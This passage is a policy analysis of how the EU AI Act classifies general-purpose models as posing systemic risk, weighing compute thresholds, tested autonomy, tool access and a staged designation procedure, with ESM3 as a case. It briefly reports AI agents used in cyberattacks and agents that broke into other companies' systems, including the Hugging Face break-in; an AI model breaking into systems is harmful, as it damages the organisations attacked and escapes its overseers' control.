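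These figures cover only pre-training, but the Commission also counts reinforcement learning and the generation of private synthetic data. Including these could put DeepSeek-V4-Pro over the threshold. DeepSeek said that later training for V3.2 took more than 10 percent as much compute as its pre-training. If the same was true of V4-Pro, its total would be just over 10^25, and the law would presume that it has high-impact capabilities. To reach the threshold, GLM-5 would need additional compute equal to nearly half of what its pre-training used. V4-Flash would need an additional three times its pre-training compute, so it is probably well below the threshold even on the Commission's broader count.

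The weak point of this evidence is the benchmark. OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 because of contamination, and a high score on it may exaggerate how well a model handles long, unfamiliar work. For example, Kimi K2 Thinking scored less than four points below the 74.9 percent that OpenAI reported for GPT-5, which had come out three months earlier. But METR estimated Kimi K2 Thinking's time horizon at about 54 minutes, compared with 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5.

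The legal definition makes this gap important, because high-impact capabilities must match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Suppose an open model is six months behind a leading model with a time horizon of 40 hours. If horizons double every 3.6 months, six months is about 1.7 doublings, and the open model's horizon is:

40 / 2^(6/3.6) ≈ 12.6 hours

That is slightly longer than METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, the leading model it had measured in March 2026. An agent at the frontier in spring would therefore be far behind it by autumn, though it could still cause as much harm.

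So the compute threshold misses capable agents, but many of them may also fail the Act's relative test of capability. The argument is strongest for designation, where the Commission can rely on a model's equivalent "impact" as well as its capabilities. A free model with a 12-hour horizon and very many users might qualify on that basis, though its reach would be at least as important as its autonomy.

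### Attacks with cheap open models

Attackers already use AI agents. On 24 November 2026, the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in such attacks since September. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) describes attackers who combine automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to models.

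This is the most direct evidence from outside the leading companies' own tests that autonomy and tools matter. The attackers could connect an existing model to software that ran the attack, so they did not need to train anything. The centre found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, as one would expect when an agent takes over work that used to need a person at each step.

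It is not known whether any of the models involved falls below 10^25 operations. The table shows that attackers could have chosen a model below that threshold, but not that they did. Resold access probably involves commercial models from large companies, and many of those models are above the threshold. The centre also said that the attacks were not novel and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. Even if the models were below the threshold, it is therefore uncertain whether the attacks amount to a systemic risk as the Act defines it.

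Classification would also come too late for models that attackers have already downloaded, because the Commission can restrict a model's availability on the EU market but cannot delete copies from private computers. The Article 55 duties would do more good before a provider's next release, when it could still test the new model for offensive abilities and decide whether to publish it. If the Commission wants to use autonomy to identify open models that pose systemic risk, it therefore needs autonomy test results before release.

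### Tools as a substitute for training

A model with a calculator does not need to learn long division, and a model with a search engine does not need to memorise as many facts. Tools can therefore substitute for some extra training. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) tried to measure how much.

The compute-equivalent gain of an enhancement, such as a tool or a scaffold, is an estimate of how much more training compute a model would need to reach the same benchmark score without it. If a model with a web browser performs as well as a model trained with five times the compute but no browser, the gain is five.

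Davidson and colleagues reviewed published results for five kinds of enhancement: tools, scaffolds, better prompts, methods of choosing among several answers, and improved training data. Most improved performance by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some by more than a twentyfold increase would. Any fine-tuning they needed typically cost less than 1 percent of the original training.

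A fivefold gain would have a large effect near the EU's threshold:

5 × (2 × 10^24) = 10^25 FLOP

A model trained with a fifth of the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations could, with the right tool, perform like a model trained at the threshold without that tool. If the tool's benefit equalled a twentyfold increase in training compute, 5 × 10^23 operations would be enough. The Act counts the compute used for fine-tuning but adds nothing for the tool itself, so the smaller model would stay far below the threshold for presuming systemic risk.

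Davidson and colleagues, however, ran no experiments of their own, and their figures come from earlier models that had little or no training in using tools. Developers now train models to operate command lines and browsers. The scores in the table above already reflect tool use, so it would be a mistake to multiply those models' compute by five and conclude that they exceed the threshold.

Most later measurements are in benchmark points, which are hard to convert into training compute. METR's *Measuring the impact of post-training enhancements* (2024) found that OpenAI's further training of GPT-4 raised its score on agent tasks by 26 percentage points, about as much as the step from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. METR's own work on tools, prompts and scaffolds added only 8 points, which could have been due to chance. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* (2025) found that changing the scaffold moved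 GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15.

METR's result suggests that the large gains came more from a model's skill in using tools than from the tools themselves. If that holds, the argument is much stronger for testing how well a model uses tools than for counting the tools in a particular product.

Another difficulty is that the leading models can use the same tools. Suppose a browser improves every model as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would. A model trained with 2 × 10^24 operations then performs like one trained with 10^25, and a model trained with 10^25 performs like one trained with 5 × 10^25, so the gap between them is unchanged. Since the Act compares models with the most advanced ones, tools bring a small model closer to high-impact capabilities only if it gains more from them than large models do.

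Smaller models may well gain more from tools on some tasks. A search engine should help most when a model lacks the necessary facts, and large models tend to store more of them. On long tasks, stronger models could gain more, because they are more likely to detect when a tool has returned a wrong result. Evaluators could find out by testing each model with and without the tools and comparing the improvements. The 2023 figures do not show which models gain more, because they compare a model that has a tool with larger models that do not.

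### Making designation predictable

Annex XIII already requires the Commission to consider autonomy and tools, but it gives no scores or weights. A company with a model like DeepSeek-V4-Flash can calculate that the presumption does not apply, but it cannot tell whether the Commission will designate the model anyway. A published test would let the company measure the model before release and prepare for the extra duties if the result was high. Courts could also review a designation more easily by comparing it with a method the Commission had announced in advance.

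Such a method would partly bind the Commission even if published only as guidance. In *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005), a competition case, the EU's Court of Justice held that an authority cannot depart from its own published rules of practice without giving reasons compatible with equal treatment. Companies would therefore gain some protection from arbitrary decisions, and the Commission could still depart from the method for an unusual model if it gave such reasons.

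There is no sign that such guidance is close, since the Commission has de-prioritised the designation criteria, according to Bertuzzi's *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (2026). This makes sense while the Commission is building up its enforcement, but providers below the threshold have to guess how it would use its discretion.

Few people have argued for an autonomy test for classifying models. The main early study of agents under the Act is *Ahead of the Curve* (2025), a report by Oueslati and Staes-Polet for The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit. Staes-Polet presented the research in a talk, *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act*, and defined agents technically as general-purpose models with added scaffolding. The report's main contribution is a set of governance measures linked to the Act's articles. It gives model providers particular responsibility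 because they have the most expertise and resources. This reasoning supports placing duties on providers but does not determine which models should be classified as posing systemic risk.

Gardhouse and colleagues (2026), who build on The Future Society's report, also concentrate on agents whose underlying model already carries systemic risk. They conclude that many of the Act's duties do not suit such agents. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that the law already addresses the risks of autonomous tool use and planning in principle, but applying it to agents in practice requires dedicated analysis. A published test could be part of that analysis.

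The EU's scientific and ethics advisers have come closer to endorsing special treatment for autonomy. The Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, a joint statement of 16 November 2026, calls for stronger testing and human oversight of "highly autonomous" deployments, and for Europe to be able to evaluate AI independently of the companies that build it. But a deployment is a particular use of a system, so the recommendation on testing and oversight concerns how much autonomy to permit more than what a model can do. The closest thing to a published test for classification is still the proposal by Hobbhahn and colleagues, which includes agent tasks in a wider set of benchmarks.

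Existing evaluations of models with systemic risk could supply tasks and reference results for testing models below the threshold. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the Code of Practice already requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them in ways that bring out their abilities, including with tools and scaffolds. If the Commission persuaded those providers to release enough detail, a smaller provider could compare its model with the leading ones under the same conditions.

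But the Commission could make designation more predictable by announcing which tasks and tools it uses and which results will prompt a closer look. It could still weigh the other criteria in Annex XIII before designating a model. A rule that designated models automatically based on their results would be easier for companies to predict, but also easier to evade, since a provider would know exactly which score to stay below. It would also fit poorly with designation, because the Commission has to take all seven criteria into account, and autonomy and tools are only part of one of them.

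## The case against letting autonomy or tool access decide

The Act classifies models, but much of what makes an agent useful or dangerous comes from the product around the model. Several objections to an autonomy test start from that mismatch, and others concern timing, existing rules that cover agents, and the cost to small developers. Together, these objections make a strong case against tool access as a criterion and a weaker one against autonomous ability.

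### Other companies choose the tools

Suppose a provider releases a model in January through an interface that only returns text. In March a start-up connects the model to a browser and a command line, and in June another company adds a payment account. The provider has not changed the model. But if the Commission reads "the tools it has access to" in Annex XIII literally, each addition adds to the evidence for designating the model. The provider could end up with Article 55 duties because of decisions it did not make and may not know about.

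Sun and colleagues propose a definition under which a browser is a component of the system, not part of the model. They also describe a criminal case in China in which the court divided responsibility in a similar way. It convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chat application, of producing obscene material, and faulted them rather than the underlying model because components of the system had drawn out the behaviour. The judgment has no force in the EU, but the same reasoning could apply to a company that connects a chatbot to a command line.

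The Commission's rule on modified models also usually leaves the original company as the provider. A company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The "indicative criterion" in the Commission's guidelines is that the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original. The Commission expects modifiers to become providers "only in exceptional circumstances".

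For a model trained with 6 × 10^24 operations, a third is 2 × 10^24. Three changes to that model would have different results:

- Further training with 2.5 × 10^24 operations would make the modifier a provider.
- Fine-tuning on agent tasks with 6 × 10^22 operations, or 1 percent of the original compute, would not.
- Connecting a browser, a command line and an email account uses no training compute, so it would not either.

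If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original model's compute, the guidelines use a third of a fixed threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other general-purpose model.

So a company that only adds tools to a model does not become its provider under this criterion, however much the tools extend what the model can do. Critics can fairly argue that if tools do not count as a change to the model, they should not count against its original provider. But the rule determines who is responsible for a modified model and is a poor guide to how much the model's abilities have changed. The enhancements that Davidson and colleagues reviewed improved models a great deal with little or no further training.

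Evaluators could instead measure the change directly. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) discuss two ways to do this in *A framework to categorise modified general-purpose AI models as new models*, another of the six studies for the Joint Research Centre. One compares the two versions' abilities or their answers to individual questions. The other uses proxies, such as the amount of fine-tuning, compute and data.

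Comparing individual answers can reveal changes that a total score doesn't show. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly both before and after fine-tuning, but 20 answers changed from wrong to right and 20 from right to wrong. For agents, the evaluator would need to give both versions the same tools, or might mistake the effect of a new browser for the effect of fine-tuning.

The Joint Research Centre says its experts' work informed the Commission's guidelines. The Commission still chose compute as a proxy, probably because someone modifying a model can calculate it in advance.

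The best reply to the objection about tools is to decide in advance which tools the test will use. With a standard set, the result does not depend on what other companies have connected. Evaluators could instead use the tools that the provider could reasonably have foreseen. The Code of Practice already has a similar rule for models with systemic risk. Their providers must test them with scaffolds and tools that match the expected use. To judge what use to expect, they must consider the products they plan or are considering and those they know others have built on similar models. The provider in the example would have to expect a browser and a command line, since developers routinely connect both, but perhaps not the controls of a chemical plant.

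Gardhouse and colleagues point out that a model provider cannot fully anticipate the risks that arise in a particular agent, with its own tools and surroundings. This limit matters more for preventing harm than for classification, which requires only a reasonable estimate of what the model can do. In either version of the test, the provider's legal status depends on the model it trained, not on what a customer later did with it.

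### When nearly every model can use tools

A criterion helps classify models only if some meet it and others do not. In 2023, a connection to a browser or a code interpreter set a few products apart. Gardhouse and colleagues describe agents as mainstream by 2026, and companies and individuals widely use them to write software, conduct business and automate everyday tasks.

There seems to be no published count of how many current models have tools, but developers' test results give a good indication. The seven open-weight models compared in the previous section, released between July 2025 and April 2026, all have a reported score on SWE-bench Verified, a test that models normally take with tools for reading files, editing them and running code. A criterion based on tool access would therefore put all seven in the same group as the leading commercial models, even though their estimated pre-training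 compute is below 10^25 operations.

These models still differ on tests of skill and task length. The seven scores range from 69.6 to 80.6 percent. Kimi K2 Thinking and GPT-5 can both operate a command line, but METR estimates that GPT-5's time horizon is two and a half times as long as Kimi K2 Thinking's.

Providers could also easily avoid a tool-access criterion. A company could release its model alone and publish the software that connects it to tools as a separate product, or let a partner publish it. Customers could install that software in a few minutes and have the same agent. With an open-weight model, anyone can write the connecting software.

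Few models can operate laboratory robots or a bank's payment system, and such access could greatly increase the harm a model might do. But that access is specific to one deployment, and the authority that supervises the laboratory or the bank is better placed to control it. To classify models, the Commission would learn more by giving them all the same ordinary tools and measuring how long and difficult a task they can complete.

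### Test results arrive late

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will pass the compute threshold, and it may learn this before training begins. An agent test needs a model that is at least partly trained, so such a test may not be possible by the deadline.

Suppose a provider spends three months on pre-training and two on later training. Under the compute rule, it would estimate compute before the first day and notify the Commission by day 14. A test of the finished model could not start until about day 150. A full time-horizon evaluation could take another two weeks, so the result might arrive around day 164. If the provider then had two weeks to report it, the Commission might not receive it until about day 178. If the provider released the model on day 160, people could be using it before the Commission knew how autonomous it was.

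It is also unclear when the two weeks should begin. A model may be able to complete long tasks weeks before anyone tests it. If the period began when the model gained this ability, a provider could miss the deadline without knowing. If it began with the test result, a provider could delay the deadline by postponing the test. A rule based on autonomy would therefore need a fixed date for testing, such as a set number of weeks before release.

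Designation avoids part of the problem because the provider does not have to recognise when its model qualifies. The Commission can designate a model at any time, and the duties begin when it informs the provider. Some of the other evidence in Annex XIII, such as the number of users, also becomes available only after release, so lawmakers evidently accepted that designation would sometimes come late.

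But delay matters more for a measure that changes as fast as autonomy. Suppose a model matches the longest time horizon of any model on the day of its test, and the Commission takes three months to hear the provider and reach a decision. If the longest horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it has meanwhile grown by a factor of:

2^(3/3.6) ≈ 1.8

The provider can ask the Commission to reassess the designation after six months if it has new reasons. By then, nine months after the test, the best model's horizon would be about 5.7 times as long as the designated model's (2^(9/3.6)), and the provider could argue that its model no longer matches the most advanced ones. A designation based on autonomy alone would therefore become hard to defend within a year, even though the original decision was correct.

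Providers could test partly trained versions of a model or forecast its results. The Commission already accepts forecast benchmark results from providers that contest their classification, but forecasts of autonomy would be less reliable because the ability to complete long tasks depends heavily on later training. Cotra's forecast of overall progress in 2026 also proved much too low.

The timing objection would be decisive if autonomy replaced compute as the test, because the Commission would lose its early warning. It is much weaker if autonomy is an additional test, because the Commission would otherwise usually get no warning, even a late one, about a model below the compute threshold.

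### What the Code of Practice already covers

Using autonomy to classify models may seem unnecessary if providers of the most advanced models already have to manage the risks of autonomy. In its answer on agents, the European Commission lists the relevant provisions of the Code of Practice. These provisions separate ability, access and permission more clearly than Annex XIII does.

| Provision in the Code | What it covers | What it concerns |
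|---|---|---|
| Appendix 1.3.1, point 5 | Operating autonomously | Autonomous ability |
| Appendix 1.3.1, point 7 | Planning, forecasting and strategising over long periods | Autonomous ability |
| Appendix 1.3.3, point 1 | Access to tools, computing power and physical systems | Tool access |
| Appendix 1.3.3, point 4 | The level of human oversight | Permitted autonomy |
| Appendix 1.3.3, point 12 | Interactions with other AI models and systems | Groups of agents |
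| Appendix 3.2, second paragraph | Testing with the tools and scaffolds expected in use | Autonomous ability and tool-use skill |
| Measure 5.1, point 7 | Techniques for making systems of many agents safe | Safeguards |

Appendix 1.3 describes possible sources of systemic risk that a provider has to consider when it identifies the risks its model might create. For example, the provider of a model that can plan over long periods would have to ask what could happen if customers gave the model a command line and let it act without human approval.

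The provider then combines its test results with risk scenarios, estimates of harm and information gathered after release. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, independent evaluators play a key part. The provider must decide whether the risk is acceptable, leaving a safety margin for uncertainty and future improvements in the model's abilities. If the risk is unacceptable, the provider must restrict or withhold the model, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

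For models already in the systemic-risk class, the objection is correct. A second classification based on autonomy would add no duties.

But these provisions do not bind providers outside the class. The developer of a model like DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which is probably well below the compute threshold, does not have to test what its model can do unattended. So the best evidence that a model belongs in the class would come from tests that only providers already in the class have to run.

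The gap is wider for open-weight models. Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, including evaluation results, and give it to the AI Office on request, but providers of open-source models are exempt unless the model carries systemic risk. If the developer of an exempt model published no agent results, the Commission would have to use its other powers to request information or evaluate the model.

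The Code's legal effect is also limited. According to a recital in the European Union's Digital Omnibus, providers may rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate, but following it does not create a presumption that they comply with the Act. This contradicts Gardhouse and colleagues, who write that compliance with the Code provides a presumption of conformity.

### Supervising agents as products

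An agent is usually an AI system, so regulators could control the finished agent without changing how the model is classified. The Act's most demanding rules for AI systems apply to those it calls high-risk, and require risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness. These rules cover an agent if it is one of certain regulated products or a safety component of one, or if its provider intends it for a listed use in one of eight areas, such as employment, education or the administration of justice.

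The Digital Omnibus also gave the AI Office exclusive competence over an AI system when the same company, or companies in the same group, developed both the system and the general-purpose model inside it. The Office now also supervises AI systems that are part of very large online platforms and search engines. Its officials can inspect premises, examine data and question staff. These powers have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*.

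This arrangement suits agents such as Claude Code and Codex, whose developers also trained the models. One authority can examine the model's abilities, the tools the company connected and the steps that need human approval. But the arrangement leaves out many other agents, and the Act imposes few duties for some of those included.

| Agent | Who supervises it | Do the high-risk rules apply? |
|---|---|---|
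| A model developer's own agent for screening job applicants | AI Office | Yes, from 2 December 2027 |
| A similar agent that another company builds on the model | National authority | Yes, from 2 December 2027 |
| A model developer's own agent that serves as a safety component of a power grid | National authority | Yes, from 2 December 2027 |
| A model developer's own coding agent, with high-risk uses effectively excluded | AI Office | No |
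| An agent that a criminal builds from an open-weight model | No one in practice | Not in practice |

National authorities still supervise the power grid agent because the Omnibus excludes critical infrastructure from the Office's exclusive competence. Other exceptions cover AI in certain regulated products, some systems used by police, border authorities and financial institutions, and systems for the administration of justice. Businesses that only use an agent also remain under national supervision, unless they belong to the same corporate group as the provider.

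The coding agent shows the main weakness of relying on the rules for systems. The AI Office supervises the agent but has few duties to enforce, mainly the Act's prohibitions and transparency rules. Yet the agents that broke into other companies' systems in 2026 were much more like an agent with a command line than like one that screens job applicants.

Draft guidelines that the Commission published in May 2026 would bring more general-purpose agents under the high-risk rules. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that a general-purpose system would count as high-risk unless its provider consistently excluded high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A bare disclaimer would not be enough if such uses remained feasible and foreseeable. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) notes that an agent's intended purpose and risk class can be hard to determine, and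 the guidelines would help with this problem. But a provider could sincerely exclude every high-risk use and still sell an agent capable of serious cyberattacks, because none of the eight high-risk areas covers breaking into computers.

The high-risk rules will also arrive late, because the Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. If time horizons keep growing at their current rate, they will be about ten times as long by December 2027 as they are now. Enforcement can be slow too. A national authority that suspects a problem with an agent that the AI Office supervises can ask the Office to assess it, and the Office has up to four months to say whether it will act.

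A further difficulty is that the Act may not cover some agents that a company uses only internally. The research model with the largest confirmed part in the Hugging Face break-in had never been on sale. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that the Act may still cover models that companies never release. The Commission's guidelines partly support this, because they treat a model as placed on the market if a company uses it in internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. A model being tested in a laboratory may meet neither condition, and the high-risk rules help little because they depend on a system's intended use.

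Supervising systems is the right way to deal with permitted autonomy. A rule that a person must approve payments or deletions belongs in the product, where someone can enforce it. Other safeguards work better in the model. Gardhouse and colleagues give the example of preventing a model from producing prohibited content, which its developer can do more reliably than the companies that build agents with it. Those companies also depend on the developer for information about the model's limitations. Rules for systems therefore reduce the need for an autonomy test but cannot replace the developer's duties.

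### Serious risks without autonomy

The Code of Practice requires every provider in the systemic-risk class to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Only loss of control clearly depends on a model acting without human direction. Autonomy makes cyberattacks cheaper and more persistent, but a model without it can still help a skilled attacker by finding a single flaw in a program.

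The other two risks may require no autonomy at all. A person trying to make a toxin might need only a few correct answers from a model and do the physical work themselves. A chatbot could influence millions of people through short conversations that would not count as long tasks. A specialised biological model such as ESM3, which generates proteins, might fail every command-line test. If low autonomy counted as evidence of safety, the test could keep some of the most dangerous models out of the systemic-risk class.

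The Commission can avoid this mistake by treating a high autonomy score as a reason to examine or designate a model, without treating a low score as a reason to exempt it. A provider contesting the compute presumption could still submit weak agent results as part of the evidence on general capability, but they should not outweigh strong results in, say, biology.

A high score can also mislead. A model that can work alone for 12 hours reorganising a large program may not be able to cause serious harm. Evaluators would learn more from long tasks in a dangerous field, such as breaking into a simulated company network, than from equally long ordinary programming tasks.

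### The cost to small and open-weight developers

The number of extra models in the class, and of providers for the Commission to supervise, would depend heavily on where the Commission set the threshold. Of the seven open-weight models compared earlier, six score at least 70 percent on SWE-bench Verified, four score at least 75 percent, and only one reaches 80 percent.

A fixed bar would also catch more models each year. If the best model had a time horizon of 40 hours, a bar of 12 hours would cover models up to about six months behind it. A year later, the same bar would cover models up to about 18 months behind the new best model.

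Open-weight developers would lose more than others if the Commission designated their models. They would no longer be exempt from keeping technical documentation for the authorities, preparing documentation for downstream companies and, if they are outside the EU, appointing a representative there. Designation could also affect companies that build on the model, because anyone who modified it using more than a third of the compute originally used to train it would become the provider of another model with systemic risk.

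Some of the Article 55 duties also fit open-weight models poorly. Protecting the parameters from theft makes sense only until the developer publishes them. After that, the developer cannot see what people do with the model on their own computers, so it will learn of many incidents only from the press or from victims. Testing before release is still worthwhile but expensive. Alibaba, which makes Qwen, can afford weeks of agent evaluation, but a university group or a small start-up may not be able to.

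These costs are a good argument against a low, fixed threshold, but they do not rule out an autonomy test. The Commission could compare each model with the most capable current models, which would keep the number of extra models small but miss older agents that are still dangerous. It could also designate models individually, considering their users and likely harms as well as their scores. The AI Office could run the agent test itself for the smallest developers, although its small evaluation unit could test only a few models a year.

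## Combining the measures in one procedure

The Commission could use compute, benchmarks, agent tests and designation in order of cost, so that only a few models reach the expensive steps.

Experts broadly favour using several thresholds. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) put 98 statements to experts in autumn 2024, and 166 of the 379 invited took part. Participants generally agreed that each type of threshold should serve its own purpose, such as deciding whether a system needs more scrutiny or whether its developer may deploy it. They widely agreed that compute alone should not determine whether a system poses unacceptable risk, but disagreed about what other role compute should have. The survey supports combining measures, but not any particular order for applying them. It did not cover whether thresholds are a suitable tool at all.

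### The order of the steps

1. **Compute.** The existing presumption for models above 10^25 operations stays in place.
2. **A cheap screen.** Models below that line take a set of academic questions and about 20 short agent tasks. A result close to the leading models' on either part sends a model to the next step.
3. **An agent test.** Evaluators give the model the same tools and limits as a leading reference model and compare how long and difficult a task each can complete.
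4. **Designation.** The Commission considers the strongest models from the third step under all the criteria in Annex XIII.

In the second step, a model needs to pass only one of the two parts, so a small model trained specifically to operate computers can still get through. This differs from the screening that Hobbhahn and colleagues proposed, in which a model that fails the academic questions never takes an agent test. The threshold also has to rise as the leading models improve, because most new models would now pass the 65 percent on MMLU-Pro that Hobbhahn and colleagues suggested as an illustration.

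Neither test is very informative about a model built for a dangerous specialised field, such as biology, so such a model should go straight to the fourth step.

| Step | What it adds | Rough cost for each model |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | A warning before training begins | One calculation |
| Cheap screen | Capable small and distilled models | Under $100 of computing, a day or two of staff time |
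| Agent test | Evidence of what the model can do without help | About $14,000 of computing, several weeks of staff time |
| Designation | A judgement about harm, users and the other criteria | Months of officials' and lawyers' time, perhaps a court case |

The computing costs are illustrative and assume a price of $2 per million tokens. A set of 12,000 questions, about the size of MMLU-Pro, uses 24 million tokens at 2,000 tokens per question, which costs $48. Twenty short agent tasks at half a million tokens each add $20. Running 228 longer tasks six times each, at five million tokens a run, uses about 6.8 billion tokens. Very long tasks could cost many times more.

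Providers below the compute line are not required to run the screen. But the AI Office could run it for about $70 a model, or about $7,000 for 100 models, using downloaded parameters or the access that any customer can buy. It could also ask providers informally for their own results. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues" with providers of the most advanced models as the Commission's first choice for checking compliance, before it uses formal powers. Similar talks with providers just below the line would cost little.

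### Four models under four rules

Four invented models show where simpler rules go wrong.

- **A** used 3 × 10^25 operations and performs about as well as the leading models. It has no tools.
- **B** used 4 × 10^24 operations. Its developer publishes only the parameters, and users connect their own tools. In an agent test it has a time horizon of 30 hours, compared with 40 hours for the reference model. If horizons double every 3.6 months, B is about six weeks behind.
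- **C** used 2 × 10^24 operations. Its developer sells it with a browser and a command line, but it fails most tasks that take a person longer than ten minutes.
- **D** used 10^24 operations and designs biological sequences. It cannot act autonomously, but it could help an expert make something dangerous.

Suppose a good test would include A, B and D but not C. Including D is a policy judgement, and the Act may not allow it.

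| Model | Compute alone | Compute or tool access | Compute or tested autonomous ability | Full sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | In | In | In | In |
| B | Out | Out | In | In, if the Commission designates it |
| C | Out | In | Out | Out |
| D | Out | Out | Out | Reviewed, but probably out under current guidelines |
| **Wrong inclusions** | None | C | None | None |
| **Omissions** | B and D | B and D | D | Probably D |

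Compute alone classifies A correctly only because A is as capable as expected for its compute. If A performed as poorly for its size as Llama 3.1 405B, the rule would wrongly include it until its provider won an exception.

Adding tool access makes the result worse, because the rule then covers C, which can do little with its tools, and still misses B, whose developer supplies no tools.

Testing autonomous ability classifies both B and C correctly. But if every model below the line had to take the full agent test, evaluators would spend weeks on models like C. In the full sequence, C fails both parts of the screen, so its evaluation ends there and costs less than $100.

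The sequence could miss a model that is unusually good at manipulating people. Such a model might do poorly on academic questions and short computer tasks, and people might not think of it as belonging to a dangerous field. Vanschoren proposes quick checks for manipulation that would reduce this risk, but considers such tests immature.

### How a designation proceeds

A designation of B could begin with the scientific panel. According to the European Commission's *Article 90* page, the panel may send the AI Office a qualified alert when it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions in Article 51. The alert must give reasons, describe the facts and name a contact at the provider. Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), an unofficial copy of the panel's rules, requires support from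 a simple majority of the panel's members. If all 60 seats were filled, an alert about B would need 31 votes.

The panel should choose the grounds for its alert carefully, because Article 52(4), which governs designation, mentions only alerts about a concrete risk. On a strict reading, an alert that B merely meets the conditions in Article 51 would not be enough. Article 51 contains no such limit, and the Commission can also act on its own initiative, but the panel could avoid the dispute by describing a concrete risk, such as B's ability to break into company networks without help.

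The Commission then informs the AI Board, which represents the member states, and may use its investigative powers. The Commission can designate a model without an alert, but an alert gives it a clearer legal basis for testing one. Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate models to check compliance or to investigate systemic risks from models already classified as having systemic risk, so it is an uncertain basis for testing an unclassified model against its provider's wishes. After an alert, Article 90 allows the Commission to use these powers to assess the matter the panel raised. For B, the Office could simply download the parameters.

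When a model is not public, the terms of access matter. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, lets the Commission demand a model's parameters, source code and any access that the provider's own staff have. It also lets the Commission tell the provider to switch off logging that would record how the Commission uses the model. Switching it off would help keep test tasks secret and make it harder for a provider to prepare its next model for them.

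The Commission can appoint independent experts to run the evaluation, including members of the scientific panel. The rules on independence cover matters such as shared ownership and recent contracts with providers, but they do not mention whether an expert voted for the alert. The Commission should choose experts who did not, since a provider could easily portray an evaluator who had voted for the alert as biased.

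A provider's chance to contest its model's classification depends on how the model came to the Commission's attention. A provider that notifies the Commission under the compute rule can submit arguments with its notification. If the Commission finds them insufficiently substantiated, it must reject them, and the model stays in the class. Article 52 gives providers no similar opportunity before the Commission designates a model. The implementing act gives them at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings, but only in proceedings that could lead to a fine. But the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights gives everyone a right to be heard before an authority takes an individual measure that would affect them adversely. The Commission should therefore send B's provider its evidence and give it a similar period to reply.

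If the Commission designates B after weighing the Annex XIII criteria, the provider takes on the Article 55 duties and B goes on the list of systemic-risk models that the Commission must publish. The provider can challenge the decision before the EU's General Court, normally within two months.

After six months, the provider can also ask for reassessment. Under Article 52, the request must contain "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. The provider could report, for example, that B's horizon is now a fifth of the leading model's and that most users have moved to newer models. The Commission may decline to reassess. If it reassesses and keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

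No Commission announcement of a designation has come to light, so this procedure appears to be untested.

### ESM3 as a real case

Model D resembles ESM3, a family of protein-design models from EvolutionaryScale. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) argues that ESM3's provider should have the Article 55 duties, and that designation is the easiest way to impose them soon.

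ESM3 works with a protein's amino acid sequence, three-dimensional structure and function. A user supplies some of this information and the model fills in the rest. Anyone can download the smallest version, which has 1.4 billion parameters. The versions with 7 billion and 98 billion parameters are available only through the company's interface, which filters requests for safety.

Qureshi and colleagues base their view of the danger on a "biorisk chain" of seven steps, from the intention to carry out a biological attack to the release of the agent. They judge that ESM3 could make four of the steps easier. An attacker has to succeed at every step, so modest improvements multiply. Suppose that each of the seven steps has a 50 percent chance of success. The whole chain then succeeds 0.8 percent of the time:

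0.5^7 ≈ 0.008

If a tool raises the chance to 60 percent for four of the steps, the total doubles:

0.6^4 × 0.5^3 ≈ 0.016

The evidence behind this arithmetic is weak because nobody has measured the real probabilities. Qureshi and colleagues acknowledge that their ratings are subjective and that the chain reduces large practical obstacles, such as getting materials and laboratory access, to a single step. They also cite researchers who think today's biological tools are unlikely to add much to real-world risk.

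Their legal argument faces an earlier obstacle, because the Commission can designate only general-purpose models and ESM3 may not be one. The Commission's guidelines normally require a general-purpose model to have used more than 10^23 operations in training and to generate language, but ESM3 generates proteins. The guidelines also give models of "physical systems" as an example of models that fall outside the definition.

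Qureshi and colleagues reply that the guidelines are not binding and that ESM3 performs many different tasks within biology. They also point to recital 98, under which a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision, should count as general. Read literally, however, that recital is too broad, because it would also cover a large enough weather model.

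There is also a probable error in the compute figure. Qureshi and colleagues write that the smallest version used 1.07 × 10^24 operations and trained on 771 billion tokens. The usual formula gives a much lower number:

6 × (1.4 × 10^9) × (771 × 10^9) ≈ 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP

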